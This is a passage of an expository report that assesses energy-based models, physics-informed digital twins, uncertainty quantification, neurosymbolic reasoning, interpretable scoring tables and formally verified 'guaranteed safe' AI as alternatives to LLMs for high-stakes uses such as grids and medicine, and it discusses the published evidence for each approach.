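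Now suppose a neural network learns the energy function from years of successful plans. Generator B's power reaches the city over two lines that can each carry 50 MW, and both lines were working whenever the data were recorded. If one line fails, sending 70 MW from generator B would overload the other, so the right plan is 50 MW from each generator. Because the training data include no outages, the network may still give the lowest energy to the plan that operators used most often, which takes 70 MW from generator B and 30 MW from the other generator. The search would then correctly find the lowest-energy plan, but that plan would overload the remaining line. Dawid and LeCun point out that the training data do not determine a unique energy function.

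An engineer who forgot about the lines when writing the formula by hand would make the same mistake. Adding a penalty for overloading a line solves the problem only if the sensors report that the line is down, and in the 2003 blackout the control room's alarms did not go off. Still, another engineer can read a written formula and find the missing term, whereas someone has to think of testing an outage to find the same omission in a learned function.

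Where people can write down every rule, an energy-based model is no safer than the optimisation programs that grid operators already use. Its advantage is learning rules that nobody knows how to write. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Kona could learn from examples of stable and unstable molecules and then search for new stable ones. This may well be useful, but the model would learn its rules from data, and the molecules it proposed would need the same laboratory tests as a generative model's.

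A low energy also does not tell the user how likely an answer is to be right. Dawid and LeCun describe energies as uncalibrated, because they have arbitrary units. One can convert them into probabilities with

P(y | x) = e^(−βF(x, y)) / Σ e^(−βF(x, y′)),

where the sum covers every possible answer y′ and β sets the scale. Suppose there are two answers, with energies 1 and 3. If β is 1, the first has a probability of 88%. If β is 10, the ranking is the same but the probability is almost 100%. For continuous answers with many dimensions, nobody can calculate the denominator exactly, which is one reason LeCun prefers to do without probabilities. A hospital that wanted the model to abstain when in doubt would have to compare its energies with known outcomes, as it would with an LLM's confidence scores.

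### What sudoku shows about Kona

Logical Intelligence announced Kona 1.0 in January 2026 and planned pilot programmes in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. It said it develops AI for uses where behaviour must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely". The company advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" on its product page, *Kona 1.0*.

Logical Intelligence makes a more careful technical argument in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026). According to the article, Kona learns to score partial plans as well as finished ones. The score can indicate which part of a plan breaks a constraint, and Kona can then revise that part without starting again. LLMs would still handle communication with people. The design is sensible, and quick feedback on an unfinished plan could save a lot of trial and error. But a learned score can be wrong, and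 the article says that a score is useful for planning "even if imperfectly" accurate.

Logical Intelligence's main public evidence is its own demonstration, described in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026). Kona solved 96.2% of hard sudokus, in about a third of a second on average. LLMs from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% overall, and the best of them solved 6.9%. Logical Intelligence had switched off the LLMs' ability to run code, because they could have written a program that solves sudokus by trial and error. That restriction is fair in a test of unaided reasoning, but a power company using an LLM would have no reason to impose it.

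Kona scored well but still failed on about one puzzle in 26, even though sudoku has only a few exact rules and the input contains no sensor errors. A short program that checks the rows, columns and boxes would catch every wrong grid. In a critical system, the guarantee of correctness would have to come from a check like that, which would work equally well on an LLM's output.

A research paper gives a better idea of what energy contributes. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, trained a model with only 1.8 million parameters on 1,000 sudokus and rearranged versions of them, and tested it on 422,786 others. It starts from random noise and moves step by step towards lower energy. They compared it with published results for other small models that refine their answers repeatedly:

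| Model | How it refines an answer | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EqR | Repeats a learned update | 93.0% | 99.8% (128 attempts) |
| Looped Flows | Removes noise, much like a diffusion model | 97.9% | 99.3% (5 attempts) |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Moves towards lower energy | 99.4% | 99.9% (5 attempts) |

The energy-based model did best, and its lowest-energy attempt was usually correct. When Chen and colleagues replaced its energy-based steps with a learned update and kept the rest of the design, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 99% to 60%. But Looped Flows, which has much in common with the generative models that LeCun wants to replace, did nearly as well. Kona's large lead over LLMs may therefore owe more to learning sudoku and revising the whole grid at once than to using energy.

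Chen and colleagues note that a model can settle on a wrong answer. On difficult mazes, their model scored 87.4% with one attempt and 88.3% with five, so choosing the lowest-energy answer from several attempts hardly helped. The test required one particular shortest path, which may have excluded other good paths. They tested only structured puzzles and do not know whether the method will work for more general reasoning.

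### AMI Labs, Nabla and determinism

AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. Its healthcare partner, the note-writing company Nabla, has exclusive first access to AMI's world models. LeCun is an investor in Nabla, and Nabla's co-founder Alex LeBrun became chief executive of AMI Labs. According to Axios, the two companies want to move medical note-writing software from assisting clinicians to full automation.

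Nabla (2025) blames LLMs for hallucinations and "non-deterministic reasoning" and says world models will make deterministic, auditable decisions. It hopes to be the first to offer "FDA-certifiable" agents in healthcare. Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026), in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, make similar promises and add that people will keep strong oversight. They cite research in *NEJM AI* that found benefits for clinicians, but that research concerns Nabla's existing assistant. Neither statement reports test results for a medical world model.

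A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. For example, a dosing program that ignores kidney function will recommend the same excessive dose every time.

Determinism does not require a new architecture either. An LLM is deterministic if it always picks the most probable next token and engineers prevent small rounding differences between runs. It can still invent a citation, and it will repeat that citation whenever it gets the same prompt. Among the proposed replacements, V-JEPA 2's planner samples candidate actions at random, and Chen and colleagues' model starts from random noise. Engineers can make both repeatable by fixing the random numbers, as they can with an LLM. Dawid and LeCun recommend hidden variables that let a model give several predictions, because the future is uncertain.

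Determinism does make errors easier to investigate. If a patient comes to harm, the hospital can run the same case again, see the same mistake and confirm that a correction works. But this advantage applies only to identical inputs. No two patients are exactly alike, and a deterministic program can give very different outputs for them because of a trivial difference in their notes.

The claim about auditing is stronger. A planner can record which actions it compared, what it predicted for each and how it scored them, whereas an LLM's written explanation may not match the calculation behind its answer. An auditor would still have to understand the predictions. V-JEPA 2 represents one frame of video with about 360,000 numbers, and none of them has a label such as "blood pressure". Engineers can train another model to translate these numbers, but that model can also make mistakes.

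Hand-written constraints do not remove this problem. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 180. The planner chooses a dose that should lower it by 70 and predicts a level of 110, above the safe minimum of 70. The patient's blood sugar falls to 50, even though the rule was correct and the planner followed it. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports a more basic doubt from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She says researchers do not yet know which parts of the world a world model should represent. For a hospital patient, these might include a faulty sensor or a meal brought by a visitor.

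### Certification

The companies' announcements describe certification as a goal, and none reports that a regulator has authorised a product based on AMI's world models or on Kona. In September 2026 an AMI Labs executive said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

The FDA clears or approves a particular device for a stated use, not an architecture, and the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective for that use. Devices that predict and plan can meet this standard. In 2019 the FDA authorised Control-IQ, a program for insulin pumps that predicts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the dose. Control-IQ has one task, a few inputs and an outcome that patients measure all day. An agent that managed a patient's whole treatment would need evidence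 for many more decisions. If it were fully automated, it also would not qualify for the US exemption for software whose advice a professional can review.

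## Models that combine physical theory with machine learning

A world model has to learn from examples how things fall, flow and cool, although physicists worked out many of the governing laws long ago. Coveney and Highfield want developers to start from the known laws and use machine learning for speed and for whatever nobody can write as an equation. They call this Big AI. They expect it to need less data than ordinary AI, do better on unfamiliar cases and come with reliable error bounds, though they think it will be harder to scale.

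### From a penalty to a guarantee

How strictly a model obeys a law depends on how its developers build the law in. A cup of coffee, for example, cools roughly according to

dT/dt = −k(T − T_room),

where T is its temperature, t is time and k measures how quickly it loses heat. If the coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C, and k is 0.1 per minute, it will be at 45.8°C after ten minutes.

A physics-informed neural network can learn to turn a time t into a temperature T_φ(t). Its training minimises

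average of (T_φ(tᵢ) − Tᵢ)² + λ × average of (dT_φ/dt + k(T_φ − T_room))².

The first part compares the network's output with the measured temperatures Tᵢ. The second penalizes violations of the law at many times without measurements. Suppose that at one of these times the network predicts a temperature of 50°C, falling by 2°C a minute. The equation gives a fall of 3°C a minute, so the penalty at that moment is λ × 1². The penalty only discourages violations, so the trained network may still violate the law slightly to fit a noisy measurement, or badly between the times at which the penalty is calculated.

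Developers can instead build a law into the network's structure, so that no output can break it. For example, a network might predict how heat moves between a hot cup and a cold saucer. If it outputs only the amount of heat that leaves the cup, and the program adds the same amount to the saucer, the total stays the same, apart from rounding, even when the predicted amount is wrong. But the network can still make large errors, or even move heat from the cold saucer to the hot cup. An exact constraint also does harm when it doesn't fit the situation. A real cup warms the air too, and a model that has to keep all the heat in the cup and saucer can't learn this from any amount of data.

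Another method is to run a slow simulator many times and train a neural network, called an emulator, to reproduce its results. Unless developers add one of the other techniques, this method neither enforces the physical law nor penalises violations of it. The emulator's results then follow the law only to the extent that the simulator's results do and the emulator reproduces them accurately.

Emulators are attractive because they run faster than full simulations. In *Cardiac Digital Twin Pipeline for Virtual Therapy Evaluation* (2024), 512 processor cores took 30 minutes to simulate 800 milliseconds of a heart's activity, or about one beat. But hearts are hard to emulate. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) notes that many models of heart cells change their behaviour abruptly at some threshold. An emulator that smooths over such a jump will be least accurate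 near the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous.

### A digital twin of a scarred heart

A heart attack can leave a scar with narrow channels of living muscle through it. If an electrical wave travels through such a channel and circles back, the heart may start to beat dangerously fast, a condition called ventricular tachycardia (VT). Doctors can treat VT by destroying the tissue that keeps the wave going (ablation), but first they have to find that tissue. The standard method is to trigger the arrhythmia and trace it with a catheter, but many patients' circulation can't tolerate the arrhythmia for long.

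Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions*, tested whether a simulation of the patient's own heart could find the tissue in advance. They took MRI scans of 18 patients and classified the heart muscle as healthy, dense scar or the border zone between them. Each digital twin had about four million points, roughly 0.4 millimetres apart. The program solved a reaction–diffusion equation, which in simplified form is

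∂V/∂t = ∇·(D∇V) − I/C.

Here V is the voltage across the cell membrane, and the term with D describes how that voltage spreads to neighbouring cells. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that ions carry through the membrane, which the researchers took from a standard model of a human heart cell. They stimulated each virtual heart from seven places and looked for waves that kept circling. Then they disabled tissue in the model until they could no longer start such a wave.

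The treating doctors and the modellers did not see each other's results. The twins detected 81.3% of the critical sites that the doctors found, but only 21.7% of their positive predictions were confirmed. With each heart divided into 17 segments, those percentages correspond to 60 flagged segments out of 306, of which 13 contained a confirmed site. The twins missed three confirmed sites. Flagging 60 segments at random would have found about three of the 16.

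Some of the 47 apparent false alarms may have been correct predictions. The doctors usually stimulated the heart from fewer places than the modellers did, and they could trace the critical part of the circuit in only 16 of the 43 arrhythmias they triggered. Other false alarms may have occurred because the twins did not account for drugs. Seven of the patients had been taking amiodarone, which suppresses arrhythmias and stays in the body for weeks, and they stopped only one week before the procedure.

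Doctors at Johns Hopkins University have since used digital twins to guide treatment. According to *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), the FDA limited their trial to one institution and ten patients, and doctors could not trigger VT in any of them at the end of the procedure. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports that two patients had a brief episode while healing, but all ten were free of arrhythmia more than a year later. It gives the usual long-term success rate as 60%.

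Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. That is still above 60%, but ReachMD's *Digital Twin–Guided VT Ablation Shows Early Feasibility* (2026) notes that the trial had no control group. The ten patients might also have done better than average with ordinary ablation.

*Digital Twin Models in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a randomised trial on a different arrhythmia, atrial fibrillation. The 87 patients received either standard ablation or the ablation pattern that had worked best in a simulation of their own heart. Within a year, the arrhythmia returned in 14% of the simulation group and 41% of the standard group. In another study in the review, simulation did not make ablation more effective, but it allowed doctors to destroy less tissue.

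The VT twins rely on equations for their predictions, so their success is better evidence for physical theory than for combining it with machine learning. An emulator is a better test of the combination. *Digital twins and Big AI* (Coveney, Highfield and colleagues, 2025) calls the work in *Fast and accurate prediction of drug induced proarrhythmic risk* (Dominguez-Gomez, Zingaro and colleagues, 2024) a striking example, though the praise isn't independent because Mariano Vázquez is an author of both papers. The emulators, one for each sex, learned from 3D heart simulations to predict how a drug changes the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically. Lengthening it too much can cause a fatal arrhythmia.

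*A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* compares the emulators' predictions, based on laboratory measurements of the drugs, with estimates from patients:

| Drug | Predicted critical concentration | Estimate from clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Verapamil | 246 ng/mL | 232 ng/mL |
| Dofetilide | 0.38 ng/mL | 0.41 ng/mL |

Both predictions are within about 7%, which is impressive for drugs whose critical concentrations differ by a factor of several hundred. But two drugs are a small sample, and the verapamil results were not corrected for heart rate, which affects the QT interval.

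### How engineers test a simulation

To verify a simulation, engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly. A simple program might calculate the coffee's temperature in one-minute steps and get 44.4°C after ten minutes, which is 1.3°C too low. Half-minute steps give 45.1°C and cut the error roughly in half, as the theory of this method predicts. If the error didn't shrink that way, the engineers would look for a bug.

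Researchers validate the simulation by comparing it with a real cup of coffee. If evaporation cools the coffee faster than the equation allows, the program will be wrong no matter how small its time steps are. They quantify the simulation's uncertainty by varying the inputs they don't know exactly. If the cooling constant k could be between 0.08 and 0.12, the temperature after ten minutes could be between 41°C and 51°C.

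Testing every combination of input values takes a lot of computing when many inputs are uncertain, because ten values for each of ten inputs require ten billion runs. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) describes how Coveney, Wouter Edeling and colleagues handled this problem in CovidSim, the epidemic model that influenced Britain's first lockdown. They picked 60 of its 940 inputs to study, ran the model thousands of times and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Three of these accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with suspected infections isolate.

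The exercise also showed that a single run can mislead. CovidSim magnified the uncertainty in its inputs by up to three times, and in one scenario the average death toll across all the runs was almost double the figure from the run Imperial College had published.

A neural network is much harder to treat this way, because its weights aren't physical quantities and nobody knows a plausible range for any of them. The weights also affect one another, so a full description of their uncertainty needs a number for every pair. For a billion weights, storing those numbers would take about four million terabytes.

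### Edeling and Coveney's method

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, avoid the table by studying only a few combinations of weights. After training, a network's weights lie roughly at the bottom of a valley, where changing them increases the loss. In some directions the valley is steep, because the data strongly constrain the weights, and in most it is almost flat. The method finds the steepest directions by calculating how the curvature acts on one direction at a time. In direction j, it then lets the weights vary randomly with variance

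σⱼ² = 1/(βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²),

where λⱼ is the steepness, σ₀² is the variance before the data constrain the weights, and β controls how strongly the data count. Running the network with many such random changes gives a range of predictions. Edeling and Coveney add directions until their 90% ranges contain at least 90% of a set of held-out cases.

The result depends heavily on β. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples, so the steep directions soon allow almost no variation. The program then has to add many flat directions, where large changes can distort the predictions. Edeling and Coveney instead base β on the average loss per example, so it doesn't grow with the amount of data.

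| Task | Weights | Directions needed, average loss | Directions needed, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy curve, 50 training points | 2,701 | 2 | 31 |
| Noisy curve, 1,000 training points | 2,701 | 2 | 43 |
| Strength of concrete from its ingredients | About 1 million | 3 | More than 50 |

With 50 directions, the standard method's ranges for concrete still contained only about 60% of the held-out cases. Describing the uncertainty of a million weights with three directions is an achievement, but the resulting ranges were essentially the same with 1,000 training points as with 50, even though more data normally make an estimate more certain.

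The 90% coverage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Edeling and Coveney chose the number of directions to reach 90% on the same held-out cases they used to measure coverage. Conformal prediction could produce 90% ranges from those cases with much less computation, and its guarantee would hold for new cases of the same kind. The new method would be more valuable if its ranges widened when a network was given unfamiliar data, but the preprint does not test this.

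The third network they tested is a generative model with about 1.6 million weights. It generates molecules as strings of characters, one token at a time, much as an LLM generates text. With its weights fixed, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. When they varied the weights in one direction, using the average loss, the number fell to 6,863, and with three directions it fell to 4,435. They only meant to test how sensitive the model was, since its probabilities were already reasonably well calibrated. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can produce useful error bars for a generative model.

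Highfield acknowledges that nobody has shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. An LLM with a trillion weights has about 600,000 times as many weights as the largest network tested. Edeling and Coveney suggest trying the method next on fine-tuned LLMs, which are often overconfident. Related methods need a lot of memory because they store many lists, each as long as the full list of weights. Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* by compressing the weights first and then looking for the important directions in the smaller space.

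Even a method that worked on the largest LLM would miss some errors. For example, a model may treat a hospital's use of a portable X-ray machine as a sign of severe illness. If the training data strongly support that pattern, small changes to the weights will hardly affect the prediction, so the range of predictions will stay narrow even at a hospital where the pattern fails.

### Missing equations, failed training and chaos

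Many processes in medicine and society have no known equation. Coveney and Highfield concede that their approach may struggle in such fields. No law of physics predicts whether a patient will keep taking the tablets. Where scientists know part of the answer, a network can learn just the rest. For the coffee, they could write

dT/dt = −k(T − T_room) + g(T),

and train a network g to represent evaporation. This leaves less to learn from data, though g can still fail at temperatures it never saw. A discharge summary has no equation to start from, so Big AI offers no replacement for the LLM that writes it.

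A physics-informed network can also fail to train when the equation is known. A constant temperature of 20°C satisfies the cooling law perfectly and is wrong only because the starting temperature is higher. If the network's output starts at 90°C and drops to 20°C between two of the times at which training checks the equation, the penalty will be small, but the predicted temperature at ten minutes will be almost 26°C too low. Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed in 2021 that such networks can fail on fairly simple equations for how substances drift and react. The networks could represent the right solutions, but training did not find them. Starting with an easier version of the equation and gradually making it harder greatly reduced the errors.

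If the equation and all its inputs are known, a conventional solver is usually the safer choice. Physics-informed networks are more useful when some measurements are missing. Coveney and Highfield cite fluid dynamics, where these networks are used to estimate quantities that researchers may be unable to measure directly.

Chaos limits every predictor, whether it uses theory, data or both. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, making the starting measurements 1,000 times more accurate adds only about 20 days of useful prediction. Forecasters therefore use ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. These work only if small differences grow as fast in the model as they do in reality. Coveney and Highfield cite research from 2023 in which AI weather models failed to reproduce this growth.

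Physics-based simulations have a related problem, because computers round numbers. For example, one sequence starts with a number between 0.5 and 1, and each step doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. For almost every starting number, the exact sequence never settles down. A computer that stores 24 binary digits loses one at each step and reaches exactly zero within 24 steps. Coveney and Highfield think the long-term answer may include analogue computers, which don't round in this way but have other errors, such as electrical noise.

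Simulators can also have the wrong inputs or omit something important, as the stability calculations for disordered crystals do. In heart twins, the scar is one weak point because researchers can interpret the same scan in different ways. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* describes a system that simulates several plausible versions of a patient's scar and combines the results into a map of possible targets.

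An emulator copies its simulator's errors and adds some of its own, but its speed can help researchers measure the effect of uncertain inputs. A thousand runs of the 30-minute heartbeat simulation would occupy its 512 processor cores for three weeks, while a trained emulator could do a thousand runs very quickly. The resulting range of outputs would reflect only the inputs the researchers chose to vary. If the simulator had no term for amiodarone, the range would not include the drug's effect.

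## Systems that reason with explicit rules, proofs or probabilities

Some researchers want high-stakes systems to rest on explicit statements, such as prescribing rules, that people can read and a program can apply exactly. Their proposals use rules of inference, short scoring tables, proofs about a model of the world, or probabilities for competing explanations. A pharmacist can add amiodarone to a list of prescribing rules by writing one line, whereas researchers adding it to a heart simulator have to work out how the drug changes the currents in each cell.

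### Sound reasoning from a wrong drug list

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, as Lenat and Marcus proposed to do with LLMs and Cyc. In a common design, an LLM translates a question into formal statements and a rule engine derives the answer.

Amiodarone slows the breakdown of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can destroy muscle at high levels. The American label therefore limits simvastatin to 20 mg a day for patients on amiodarone. As a formal rule for a patient p, this is

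Takes(p, amiodarone) and Dose(p, simvastatin) > 20 → Warn(p).

Suppose Ann's notes list amiodarone, and her doctor prescribes 40 mg of simvastatin. The LLM produces the facts Takes(Ann, amiodarone) and Dose(Ann, simvastatin) = 40. The engine then derives Warn(Ann), and a pharmacist can follow every step.

Suppose the notes read "amiodarone held before the procedure, resumed at discharge", and the LLM relies on the word "held" and records that Ann does not take amiodarone. The engine reasons correctly from that record and gives no warning, so Ann gets twice the permitted dose. Leaving amiodarone out of the facts would have the same effect in the many rule engines that treat anything they cannot derive as false. A safer design would have the LLM mark each drug as taken, not taken or unclear, and send the unclear ones to a pharmacist.

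The rule can also be wrong. If Ann had stopped amiodarone last week, "does not take amiodarone" would be true, but the drug stays in the body for weeks. A pharmacist who noticed this could correct the rule once and fix the error for every patient, which is much harder to do with an LLM's weights.

### How often the translation is right

Tests of these systems are most useful when they separate translation from inference. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reports how often the formal statements run, how often the answer is right when they do, and how often the complete system is right, including any fallback. The last figure can overstate how much the rule engine contributes, because when the statements don't run, some systems let the LLM reason in ordinary language or simply guess.

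In *NL2LOGIC* (2026), researchers took an existing system called Logic-LM, kept its solver, and replaced its translator with one that handles a sentence clause by clause. They tested it on ProofWriter, a set of reasoning problems in plain English:

| Language model | Statements that ran, original translator | Statements that ran, new translator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 1% | 58% |
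| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 8% | 90% |

When the statements ran, accuracy was also about 31% higher on average. The solver had not changed, so the gain came from better translation or from a change in which problems had statements that ran. These are very small models. The original translator also did much better in some other tests, where up to 94% of its statements ran.

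A statement can run and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into linear temporal logic, a language for what must happen over time. For example, "whenever the pressure is high, the valve must open then or later" becomes

G(high → F open),

where G means "at all times" and F means "now or later". If the translator swaps the two conditions, the formula requires high pressure after every opening of the valve. It is still well formed, and a grammar check would pass it.

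The system's formulas were well formed 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% passed every automatic check, including a check that the requirement could be met. But only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended requirement, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general LLM in the comparison, the share of equivalent formulas was 15.4%. That model is now old, and the test counted nearly correct formulas as wrong, so current systems may do much better. An engineer would still need a way to find formulas that pass the checks but have the wrong meaning.

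*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compared LINC, which joins an LLM to a logic solver, with LLMs that reason without one. LINC was more robust, but the LLMs alone were more accurate, mainly because LINC's translations into logic were inconsistent.

*Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes several remedies. Developers can split long sentences before translating them, return the engine's error messages to the LLM, or translate a formula into English and back to see whether it changes. A clinic could translate the formula into English and read it to the patient. If a nurse read out "you do not take amiodarone", Ann would correct it.

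### A score that a neurologist can add up

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough for people to inspect. She objects to building an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. The opaque model would be unnecessary if the explanation always agreed with it, but if the explanation disagrees in 10% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether it will disagree for the next patient.

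One of Rudin's examples is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients whose brain waves doctors are recording. Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun, Rudin and colleagues built it using 5,427 recordings and published it in 2017.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| One of three specified repeating patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
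| A repeating pattern with extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

For a total of s points, the estimated risk is

1 / (1 + e^(3−s)).

A patient's estimated risk is 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two and 50% with three. If a doctor learns of an earlier seizure that was missing from the notes, the patient's score might rise from one to two, and the doctor can see why the risk more than doubled. A computer chose the points by searching for small whole numbers that fitted the data well, with a penalty for each extra line in the table.

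Rudin argues that such models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. In the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, the readable model gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived about 86% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, did so about 85% of the time. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs much like a scoring table. Machine learning had no advantage on average in comparisons with a low risk of bias, and looked better mainly in those with a high risk.

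These results predate the newest models, and a weighted sum with 200 inputs is not simple. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that when data are noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well, and one of those models is likely to be simple. Developers can test this on their own data by fitting both simple and complex models.

The approach suits images and text less well because a single pixel or word means little on its own. A tumour can appear anywhere in a mammogram, so it would not make sense to assign fixed points to the brightness of one pixel. In a clinical note, the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a phrase several words later. Someone has to turn the image or text into features first. For 2HELPS2B, a neurologist does this by reading the brain waves, and any mistake in that reading carries over into the score.

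If a neural network extracts the features, part of the model is still opaque. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that match parts of a picture to parts of training pictures and show the user the matches. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that barely visible changes, such as those from image compression, could alter the network's similarity score for two parts.

A scoring table can't draft a discharge summary, and its score reflects only the factors it lists. 2HELPS2B doesn't list anti-seizure drugs, so a patient who has just had a strong dose keeps the same score. But a doctor can find that omission by reading the table's six lines.

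### A proof about a reservoir

People may be able to prove something about what a system does even when it is too complicated to inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a guarantee requires a world model of the system's surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable results, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model.

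Suppose a learned program controls the gates of a small reservoir, and the specification is that the water never goes over the top. In the world model, a storm raises the water by at most 20 cm an hour for at most six hours, and fully open gates lower it by 15 cm an hour. The water can then rise by no more than

6 × (20 − 15) = 30 cm.

If the verifier proves that the program always leaves 30 cm free before a storm and opens the gates fully when one begins, the water can't go over the top in any storm the model allows.

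The proof applies to the real reservoir only if the model is accurate. If a storm lasts eight hours, the water rises 40 cm and overflows. If the gates jam half open, it rises 75 cm. In both cases the proof is still valid, but it no longer describes the reservoir. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that many of the dangers people most want to rule out involve things too complex to model, such as the human body, and that measuring their starting condition in enough detail would cost too much.

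Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require, and that where possible it should deliberately allow for more than can really happen. The reservoir's engineers could assume storms of up to 12 hours and leave 60 cm free. This reply works well for a reservoir, although the town would have less water stored for the summer. It is weaker for a hospital patient, because a model that included every possible reaction to a drug would probably rule out every treatment.

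Engineers could also learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that make predictions and build a symbolic summary that a verifier can analyse. An agent could then detect and correct departures from its specification. This is a research plan, though it draws on existing methods for measuring how far a summary differs from the original. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveyed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. A faulty sensor can still lead to an unsafe decision, as in the blood-sugar example.

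### Britain's programme moves towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. The original aim was to use advanced AI in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only with such a safeguard.

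In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to create.

*Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan by new director Nora Ammann, moves that £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. It adds that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end. One of those teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works.

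The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides good evidence that such proofs are worth having. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood prolonged attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs took a lot of work, which AI that can already prove hard theorems may reduce.

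ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the growing threat of cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the objection to world models is also weakest for software, because a computer follows its formal description much more closely than a patient or a river does. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its main results will probably concern code, so they will provide little evidence about whether the same method can protect a hospital ward.

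Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The plan therefore includes work on finding hidden assumptions and on monitors that compare the real system with its model during operation. A monitor at the reservoir could warn the town when a storm entered its seventh hour. Whether the warning came early enough would depend on how much water the town could still release.

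### Claims, facts and explanations

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants an AI system to report how likely its answers are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to agents that plan and pursue goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a program first sorts the training data. The program treats direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of running code as facts. It records most other text as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date. A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, including statements that appear in the data only as claims.

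This is meant to stop the system from mistaking repetition for evidence. Suppose websites are right 80% of the time about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If one website calls it safe, the probability that it is safe is 80%. If three websites agree and reached their conclusions independently, it is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%.

If two of the three pages copied the first, the probability that the claim is true is still 80%. An LLM trained on all three learns to repeat the claim more confidently whether or not they were copied. The Predictor should evaluate whether one source explains all three pages, but it can do so only if the data contain signs of copying.

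The system can also average over explanations. A second part, the Explainer, proposes explanations z, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z),

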